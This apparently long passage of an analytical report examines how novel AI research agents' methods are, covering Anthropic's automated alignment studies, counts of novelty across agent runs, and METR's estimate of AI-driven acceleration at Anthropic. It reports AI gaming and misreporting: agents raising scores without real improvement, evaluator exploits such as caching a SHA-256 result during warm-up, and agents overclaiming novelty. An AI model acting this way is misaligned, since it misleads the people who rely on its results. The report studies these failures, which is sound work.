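Suppose the teacher picks answer A and is right 60% of the time on such examples, while the student gives B a probability of 80%. Then A gets $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$ and B gets $0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$, so B becomes the more likely label, at about 73%. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method then estimates the teacher's errors again. This procedure is expectation–maximisation, a statistical technique from the 1970s.

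Wen and colleagues call some of the agents' ideas "alien" and give overlap density as their example. But Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, had already used that name for an idea about the same problem. Some training examples contain both an easy pattern, which the weak teacher can recognise, and a hard one, which only the strong student can learn. The teacher labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. Shin and colleagues recommended collecting data with many such overlaps and gave an algorithm for finding them. The agent's method computes its scores differently, from four signals of how well a label fits the student's representation, but the idea of choosing training examples for overlap had already been published. The agent may have learned it from its training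 data.

EleutherAI, an open research group, had also tried related techniques for weak-to-strong training, such as modified loss functions and several kinds of probe, with generally negative results. The agents found versions and combinations that worked on this task, which takes skill and patience. But all five methods rest on ideas from earlier work, so none counts as a new method.

### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude

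Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to other tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the code results worse. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

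The 0.94 is better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data for the chat task in effect became part of the search. Some agents in both of Anthropic's studies also tried to raise their scores in ways that didn't improve the method, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

Wen and colleagues also tried the posterior-label method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Under the Bayes formula, the method can correct a teacher's label only if the student assigns a fairly high probability to the other answer. If the student gives each answer 50%, the teacher's label stands. Wen and colleagues found that the production model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

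They suspect that they asked for those preferences too crudely, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B. They also tested only one method at scale, and it was not the highest-scoring of the five. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents' ideas can't work at scale, but a PGR close to 1 on two small models did not guarantee that they would. Anthropic says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

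### Ten alignment failures

In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours.

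Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and submitted the code to a monitoring model for approval. The target model was then trained with this method for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt. The short cycle allowed around 150 to 200 attempts for most failures but also favoured methods that work quickly. Only two of the 1,601 proposals used reinforcement learning as their main method.

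This time the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share $c_i$ of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score that the method had closed. The total is the geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero.

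The agents found a method that worked for each of the ten failures. The methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). They also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly did better under Petri too, an automated audit in which one language model invents situations to provoke the behaviour and a judge rates the replies.

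Having several benchmarks mattered. When one team worked on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) with a single benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. For deception, a mid-ranked method got 5.4 in the Petri audit and the winner got 5.7, where lower is safer and the untrained model got 7.5. The two methods are within each other's margins of error, so the winner's higher benchmark score brought no measurable gain outside the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues checked this for only two failures, with four methods for each, and prompt injection showed a small further gain.

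The methods that improved safety may also have made models worse at following instructions. Every winning method had to pass a check on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but Chen and colleagues report that instruction-following scores still fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check rejects only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, because the tests are small and the scores noisy.

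### Why Anthropic doesn't call it a direct comparison

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours per idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers wrote down a method, and Chen and colleagues implemented it. No one on the human side could see a result, fix a bad setting and try again, which is most of what the agents did, so Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A single revision might have fixed some of those ideas.

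The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods are each scored with some random error, the highest score will typically be more than two and a half standard deviations above the true value. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human ideas 20%, but the agents' number averages the winners of several runs, while the human number averages six first attempts. The agents' best method on deception was 20% better than the best human idea.

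### Methods from the literature

The agents' methods mostly came from published work. Before each run, four other agents searched the literature and wrote up known methods as recipes. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposals followed one published technique, in which a model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that agents may not need expert guidance, but both groups had read the same survey of human research.

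The winning method for sycophancy combined two known techniques. It pushed the model's internal states away from a sycophantic direction, then trained the model to imitate this corrected version of itself. In a separate test, agents that could use only ordinary training on example answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap. Letting them also train the model to imitate its own outputs raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%.

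The winning method for deception was more distinctive. It trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything. The underlying technique, training a model to give the same answer with and without pressure, was already published, so this was a recombination with a thoughtful modification.

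Chen and colleagues also had three Claude models rate how surprising each idea was on a scale from 1 to 100, where 21 to 40 means an obvious combination and 41 to 60 a non-obvious adaptation. Human ideas averaged 42, typical agent ideas 33, and the seven winning agent ideas 36. Small differences don't mean much because the ratings come from language models, but the ratings are consistent with what the methods contain.

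The agents could be pushed to propose methods less like published work. In two extra runs, a judge rejected every proposal it rated 60 or lower for surprise. The winning method's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Part of that rise is automatic, because the filter selected for surprise, but the separate rating for difference from published work also rose, from 47 to 57 and from 47 to 69 respectively. The new winners scored as well as or better than the old ones on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the new power-seeking method was much safer than the old one, and the new sycophancy method was worse. So the agents' conventional choices were at least partly due to their instructions, and less familiar methods could score just as well on the benchmarks.

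### Production models and work without a score

The August study also included a second test on a production model, with a better result than the one in April. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The best solution was a set of about 2,400 training examples.

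In this test, Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method, so the result is about engineering. The same audit guided the search and measured the final result. Still, the result is evidence that agents can do useful alignment work on a large model when they can measure the behaviour directly in that model.

Much alignment research has no such measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents' mistakes on hard-to-check work will mostly be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice, because training removes those they catch. This isn't an experimental finding, but it explains why Chen and colleagues chose failures with benchmarks. Anthropic sees weak-to-strong supervision as a possible solution, since a method that worked across many fields could train agents to judge research that people find hard to grade. The April methods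 would first have to work on more than one pair of small models.

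## Counting new methods across hundreds of agent runs

Single cases can mislead because developers choose which ones to publish. Several teams have instead examined hundreds or thousands of agent outputs and counted how many contain something new. Their results are hard to compare because the teams asked for different kinds of work and meant different things by "new". One team found a new approach in 1.2% of solutions, another found something new in 20% of studies, and in 2024 experts rated a model's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers.

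### Three novel solutions out of 252

The lowest figure comes from *Beyond Final Scores*, a study from August 2026 by researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. They gave seven language models 36 tasks, each with a working but deliberately poor starting program, a time limit of 2 to 12 hours, and an automatic score from 0 to 1. Fifteen tasks involved speeding up software systems, ten were puzzles, seven involved developing AI models, and four involved GPU kernels. Each model attempted each task three times, and the researchers kept the best-scoring attempt, which left $7 \times 36 = 252$ solutions to sort.

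Claude Opus 4.8 first sorted each solution into one of eight categories after reading its code changes, version history and experiment journal. People then checked every solution that Opus had labelled novel, and only three kept the label. The largest category, with 111 solutions (44%), contained programs that stacked several known optimisations on a standard approach. Another 16 (6.3%) scored well by exploiting a weakness in the evaluator, and GPT-5.5 wrote eight of those.

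GLM-5.2 wrote one of the three novel solutions, a comparator, which is a circuit that compares two numbers. Reversible circuits, such as those in quantum computers, often need spare bits called ancillas to hold intermediate results, but GLM's comparator needed none. It used Fredkin gates, which swap two bits if a third bit is 1, to split the inputs and later restore them. It combined this with algebraic normal form, which writes any logical function as a sum of products in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For example, for single bits $a$ and $b$, "$a$ is greater than $b$" becomes $a \oplus ab$.

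Kimi K2.7 Code wrote a program that predicts the next frame of a video. The usual approach is to predict the whole picture. Kimi's program estimates how the parts of the current frame $x_t$ are moving, shifts them accordingly, and corrects what remains:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \text{warp}(x_t,\ \text{motion}) + \text{correction}$$

The third solution came from LongCat-2.0, Meituan's own model. It found that a small set of bits in a network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals between other layers, is a chokepoint for the network.

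The researchers point out that none of the three contains a new basic technique. Each time, the agent noticed a particular feature of the task and used familiar components in a way that standard approaches don't suggest. Video compression has used a similar motion trick for decades, so a strict reviewer could call Kimi's program a recombination. A more generous reviewer could reply that Muon also put an old procedure to a new use.

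The 1.2% may be too low. Reviewers removed false alarms but didn't check the other 249 solutions for new ideas that Opus had missed. If Opus missed one in 2% of them, the true count would be eight and the share 3.2%. Keeping only the best of three attempts also removed any original idea that scored slightly below a conventional one.

The share also depends on the denominator. The three novel solutions came from three different tasks, so at least one of the seven models found something new on 8.3% of the tasks. A laboratory that runs many models and keeps the best ideas would care more about that number. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had the two highest scores when only each model's best attempts counted, but neither wrote a novel solution. With only three cases, this is weak evidence of a difference between models. If every model were equally likely to produce each novel solution, these two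 would produce none of the three $(5/7)^3$ of the time, or 36%.

The 16 exploits would also mislead anyone who tried to measure originality automatically. In a separate experiment in the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program to compute SHA-256, a standard digital fingerprint. The program computed the fingerprint during the warm-up and returned the stored copy during the timed run. The best score rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster.

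The researchers also had Opus 4.8 improve the scaffold, and it added a reminder to consider a larger structural change whenever the score stalled. On one task, an agent that got this reminder rewrote its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The rewrite was a bigger change than tuning, but still an engineering optimisation.

### How far written ideas travel

A task with a fixed score doesn't let an agent pose a new research question, so in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied written ideas rather than experiments. They sorted papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas, gave each agent five related papers, and asked for a new question and a method. Five language models in five scaffolds, including the AI Scientist's, produced 219,655 usable ideas. All the instructions asked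 for novelty, and Agent Laboratory's told agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

Nobody could read that many ideas, so Tang and Yang used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. For people's work, Tang and Yang used the starting papers themselves in the first row of this table, and later papers that cited at least one starting paper in the other two.

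| Measure | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords that the ideas covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than human papers and stayed about 21% closer to their sources. The difference in spread held in 11 of the 12 fields, all but mathematics. Of the five models, GPT-5.4 was by far the strongest, and it stayed closest to the starting papers, at 0.289.

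The scaffold made a large difference to how far ideas were from the starting papers. A model that answered one request averaged a distance of 0.265, while Agent Laboratory, in which several agents discuss a proposal, reached 0.382, nearly the human figure. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were also more alike than those of any other scaffold.

Embeddings capture the subject of a text better than its mechanism. In June 2017 the transformer paper would have been close to dozens of other papers on machine translation, while an absurd proposal on a subject nobody studies would have been far from everything. The comparison may also overstate how widely people explore, because a citation was enough to make a paper count as follow-on work, and authors often cite papers from outside their own subject. The result is still good evidence that agents explore less widely than people, and it covers far more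 ideas than any human panel could. It doesn't show how many of the ideas contain a new method.

### What 936 agents published in twelve weeks

The third large study let agents carry out their ideas. Agents run by 35 laboratories published their work on alphaXiv, a platform for research preprints, from 19 August to 12 November 2026, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). The preprint "A Society of AI Scientists", by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes the experiment, and Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) summarizes it in detail.

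The 936 agents wrote 936 studies. People chose the broad subjects and provided the computing power and budgets. The agents chose the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, wrote the papers and reviewed one another's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most experiments used open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

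Ahmad and colleagues compared this work with human research in two ways. For the broader comparison, they took 202 agent studies and matched them with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models then rated the full texts without knowing who had written them. The Russian report gives these average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
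| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents lead humans by a wide margin in rigour and trail them slightly in novelty. However, Maier reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

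The second comparison covered only continual learning, the problem of training a model on new material without making it forget the old. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 core studies on this subject, their largest, with 166 papers that major conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026. They asked whether each one introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting. Maier reports that 20% of the agent studies and 90% of the human papers did, while Times Higher Education puts the human figure at 89%. Only 11% of the agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

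The same project produced a novelty gap of 0.4 points out of 10 in one comparison and about 70 percentage points in another. The papers in the two comparisons differ, but the way of judging probably matters more. A careful diagnosis of a known problem can score well on a novelty rating, but it often fails the second comparison's test, which is whether a paper contributed something other researchers could use.

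The 70-point gap is partly a product of selection, because every agent study on the subject counted while only accepted papers represented people. Reviewers reject papers that offer nothing new. But selection alone would have to be extreme to explain the gap. Suppose that only 20% of the human papers submitted had introduced something new, the same share as for the agents. The odds before review would be 0.2 to 0.8, and after review they were 0.9 to 0.1, so reviewers would have had to favour the new papers by a factor of

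$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.2/0.8} = 36$$

This isn't possible at a conference that accepts about a third of its submissions. If reviewers had accepted 40% of the papers with something new and 10% of the others, which is already a strong preference, about 69% of the submissions would have had to contain something new. That is still more than three times the agents' share.

The agents also had different incentives from human authors. Their community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. An agent could publish a failed idea, whereas a human author who wants a conference paper has a reason to keep working until the idea leads to a method. Under the conference's incentives, agents might have produced more methods, or might only have claimed to.

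In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores gathered around an early leader and explored less. The chains of citations between the agents' papers were no deeper than random citing would produce. According to Times Higher Education, Ahmad and colleagues concluded that formulating original questions still depends on human researchers.

### Language models as judges of novelty

Most of these counts rely on a language model at some stage, and evidence from the agents' own community gives reason to distrust it. In the last week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Referees that read only the text noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the corrections mentioned the problem. Maier also reports that all 21 text-only judges in one test failed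 a simple check that used scrambled text. The Gemini ratings came from text-only judges too, so a novelty gap of 0.4 points is weak evidence.

Running the code made the reviews much more reliable by helping to catch errors, but no program can test whether an idea has appeared before. To assess novelty, a judge has to know the literature, or search it well, and compare mechanisms that may go by different names.

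An agent's description of its own work is even less reliable. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, which compares papers from several coding agents, found that Kimi Code presented 79% of its papers as novel methods, usually with an acronym for a name. The papers still scored low on novelty because many of the ideas read like repackaged existing work, so counting new methods by title would greatly overstate how inventive the agent was.

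Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, tried to make the judgment more systematic. They selected 18 open problems from engineering competitions and scientific optimisation, all with known solutions but no known optimum, and collected the known solutions from leaderboards and papers. A solution $s$ receives two scores:

$$G(s) = V(s) - V^*_\text{known}, \qquad N(s) = C(s)\,\min_{h}\, D(s,h)$$

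The performance gain $G$ is the solution's result $V(s)$ minus the best known result. The novelty $N$ is the smallest distance $D$ between the solution and any known solution $h$, as judged by an AI agent. $C(s)$ is 1 if the solution meets the problem's constraints and 0 otherwise, so an invalid program can't count as novel.

A solution that is both better and very different counts as a breakthrough. One that is better but similar is a performance innovation, and one that is different but about as good is a conceptual innovation. A very different solution that performs much worse is a failed exploration. AlphaEvolve's faster kernels, for instance, would be performance innovations.

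Zhang and colleagues tested agents that mostly ran on DeepSeek-V3.1, and these remained significantly below the best human results on complex tasks. Some agents produced approaches very different from the known ones, but the approaches weren't robust enough to improve performance. This fits the low count in *Beyond Final Scores*, where new approaches were judged for originality only if they scored better than the same model's other two attempts. But the models in the two studies are about a year apart, and newer agents might turn more of their unusual ideas into working programs.

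InnoGym's novelty score $N$ can also overstate an agent's originality when a paper is missing from its collection of known solutions. The score uses the smallest distance to a solution in the collection, so adding another can lower $N$ but never raise it. Gupta and Pruthi found the same weakness in literature searches.

### Why experts once rated a model's ideas as more novel

In 2024, Si and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict these findings. Experts in their study rated machine-written proposals as more novel than human ones, but they were judging plans, and nobody had to make the ideas work before the rating.

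A plan describes what an idea is supposed to do, and unfamiliar terms can make the idea sound new, as in this study's "resonance graph" proposal. Carrying out the plan means turning its vague parts into specific code, which makes the standard technique underneath visible. Many unusual ideas also fail at this stage. An idea can therefore disappear between the proposal and the result because it was never new or because it didn't work. Better literature searches would reveal the first problem, while stronger models and more experiments might reduce the second.

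Execution doesn't explain everything, since Tang and Yang also studied unexecuted ideas and found that the agents stayed closer to existing work. The two studies measured different things. Experts who read one proposal at a time can't see that a model has made nearly the same suggestion many times before, which is what Tang and Yang measured. A model's ideas can impress each reader separately but together cover less ground than those of human researchers.

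### Why 1.2% and 20% don't measure the same thing

The two studies differ in almost everything that affects their headline figures, so the figures don't show that agents are seventeen times more original when they choose their own hypotheses.

| | *Beyond Final Scores* | "A Society of AI Scientists" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work judged | Best of three solutions to tasks set by people | Every core study on continual learning |
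| Time available | 2 to 12 hours per task | Up to 12 weeks |
| What counted as new | A core idea clearly beyond established approaches | A new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting |
| Agents | 3 of 252 (1.2%) | 20% of 125 |
| People | No comparison | 89–90% of 166 accepted papers |

The definition alone could account for most of the difference. An agent that has to speed up a given program can't propose a new benchmark or problem setting, because people have already fixed both. The 20% may include many studies whose only new element is a small test the agents built for their own use. Maier and Times Higher Education don't say who sorted the papers, or how often two judges would have agreed.

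The 1.2% figure also lacks a human baseline. Most engineers given a few hours to speed up a program would also combine known optimisations, and rightly so. If 2% of their solutions were new, the agents would be about as original as people at this kind of work. METR classified about a quarter of the first 77 nanoGPT speedrun records as inventions, which suggests a higher human figure. But those records are only the successes from two years of competition, and Muon alone took more than 12 hours to develop.

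A fair comparison would give people and agents the same tasks, starting programs and hours, and keep every attempt, including failures. An editor would rewrite the descriptions in one style to hide who wrote them. Specialists would then search for earlier versions of each idea and examine a random sample of the work that the language model had called conventional. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues came closest to this, but they covered only two questions.

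The main obstacle is the cost of human work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each side needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

solutions. If agents have new ideas 1.2% of the time and people 5% of the time, $n$ is about 320. At six hours each, the human solutions would take around 1,900 hours and cost about $290,000 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The model calls for the whole of *Beyond Final Scores* cost roughly $100,000.

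Detecting a larger difference would take far fewer solutions. If people had new ideas a quarter of the time, about 30 on each side would be enough. The 36 tasks already come with 36 expert-written solutions, so the researchers could sort those with the same rules and manual review.

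## AI-written code and faster progress inside the laboratories

New methods can be counted only if they are published, and the frontier laboratories, which use research agents most heavily, publish little of what their agents produce. They do release figures on how much of their code AI writes, how often agents finish a task, and how much faster research has become. These figures rose steeply in 2026, but it is hard to tell what they imply about new ideas.

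### What the laboratories count

The figures in this table all come from the companies themselves.

| Company | Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Low single digits (before February 2025) |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer | 8 times the earlier level (second quarter of 2026) | 1 (2021–2024) |
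| Anthropic | Success on the hardest, least specified coding tasks | 76% (May 2026) | About 26% (six months before) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Under 1% (February 2026) |
| Google | Share of new code that AI wrote | 75% | |
| OpenAI | Success on tasks of two to four hours | 46% (October 2026) | 23% (March 2026) |

A company merges code by accepting it into the shared code that everyone else builds on. Merged code has therefore passed some kind of check, but counting it doesn't show who had the idea behind it. For example, the transformer scales attention scores with a single division. If a researcher had an idea like that today, an agent might write hundreds of lines around it to load data, run tests and plot results. The agent would have written nearly all of the code without contributing to the idea.

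Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for how many lines they write. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has audited the figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

The share of research that AI leads is more relevant to whether agents produce new ideas. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, with people supervising. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate. An agent can also lead a piece of work without having an original idea for it. In METR's speedrun test, the agents led the work from the first experiment to the last, but they mostly did tuning.

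OpenAI has concentrated on the tasks that agents can finish. Its September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company uses AI in its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the research priorities, and they had to step in on over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning about the trend at the same time and said he hoped the industry would slow down.

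The rise from 23% to 46% on shorter tasks, which OpenAI reported in a November update, helps explain why agents can be very useful and still fail to complete a project alone. Suppose a project consists of four such tasks, each depending on the one before, and the agent succeeds at each with probability $p$. It completes the project without help with probability $p^4$:

$$0.23^4 \approx 0.3\%, \qquad 0.46^4 \approx 4.5\%, \qquad 0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

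A person who checks each step and restarts the failures avoids this multiplication. OpenAI's researchers work roughly this way, often with several agents at once. By the same arithmetic, projects that agents complete without help could go from rare to common fairly quickly if success rates keep rising. Real tasks aren't independent, though, and an agent that gets stuck once may well get stuck again.

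### From more code to more research

In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much extra research eight times as much code represents. He assumed that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. Under standard economic assumptions, he found that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

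A textbook model shows how such an estimate works. Let a researcher's output $Y$ depend on the code written, $C$, and on everything else, $E$, such as reading, thinking and talking to colleagues:

$$Y = C^{a}E^{1-a}$$

Here $a$ is the share of time a researcher spent coding before agents arrived. If $C$ rises eightfold and $E$ stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^a$. A researcher who spent a fifth of the time coding gets 1.5 times as much done, one who spent a third gets twice as much done, and one who spent half gets 2.8 times as much done. The gain also depends on the quality of the code. If agents need twice as many lines as people for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the researcher who spent a third of the time coding gets 1.6 times as much done instead of twice as much.

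Staff estimates are much larger. Anthropic's employees had estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for this to be true, Anthropic would have to be equally well off if it lost its AI tools but every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now, without getting tired. The extra time would cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Redwood, an AI safety group, considers a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely.

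In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that the company's survey on how staff used its models provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

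By August, Anthropic's next risk report described AI research at the company as significantly faster because of AI help but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the speed-up factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public version gave little sign that the company was this close to its own threshold of two.

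### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gave outsiders their best view of a laboratory's research. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, headcount and code, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic could decline METR's requests, and did so in a few cases.

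Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives several details relevant to METR's independence. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

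The main result rests on an index. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that models that took different tests can go on one scale. Anthropic calculates its own version, which METR calls AECI, and includes its unreleased models. METR fitted a trend to these scores before October 2025 and another after it, and compared the slopes:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per month since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per month before}} \approx 1.9$$

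At that rate, twelve months bring as much progress as about 23 months did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. METR tried other assumptions and got estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, most of which fitted the data about equally well. The bottom of that range would mean almost no acceleration, so the index alone is fairly weak evidence.

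METR also based its overall judgment on non-public evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Some members disagreed.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it added newer models. With public models only, an outsider could argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and then returned to its earlier pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in the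 trend more plausible.

### Doubts about the baseline and the benchmarks

The acceleration is a ratio of two slopes, so it can be high because recent progress is fast or because earlier progress was slow. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

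If the recent rate were the same in both calculations, the earlier rate for all developers would be $1.9/1.4 \approx 1.36$ times Anthropic's. Part of Anthropic's acceleration would then come from catching up after slower progress. The recent rates probably aren't exactly equal, so this only roughly indicates how much the baseline matters.

Before METR's assessment, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, took up a similar worry in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He considers whether a fluke, catching up or a one-off increase in computing power could instead explain a recent burst of progress. He also uses revenue to show that total growth can speed up even when no company's growth does. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been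 growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's.

METR is most confident in rejecting the computing-power explanation. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but its growth did not speed up, so it can't explain why progress sped up.

The benchmarks are a more serious problem. They consist of tasks with answers that a program or a grader can check, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train on. METR lists this focus among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right. But METR also notes that the index has at times understated how much a model's practical effects grew. Both could be true, since a model can improve greatly at checkable work but little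 at the open-ended work that the agents failed at in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate subjective and very uncertain. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up.

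The 80% applies to the extra progress and not to all of it. With a rate of 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and the part that doesn't come from AI is $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. Without AI, Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate, so AI makes it

$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the same calculation would give 1.2, and if it were 3, it would give 2.1.

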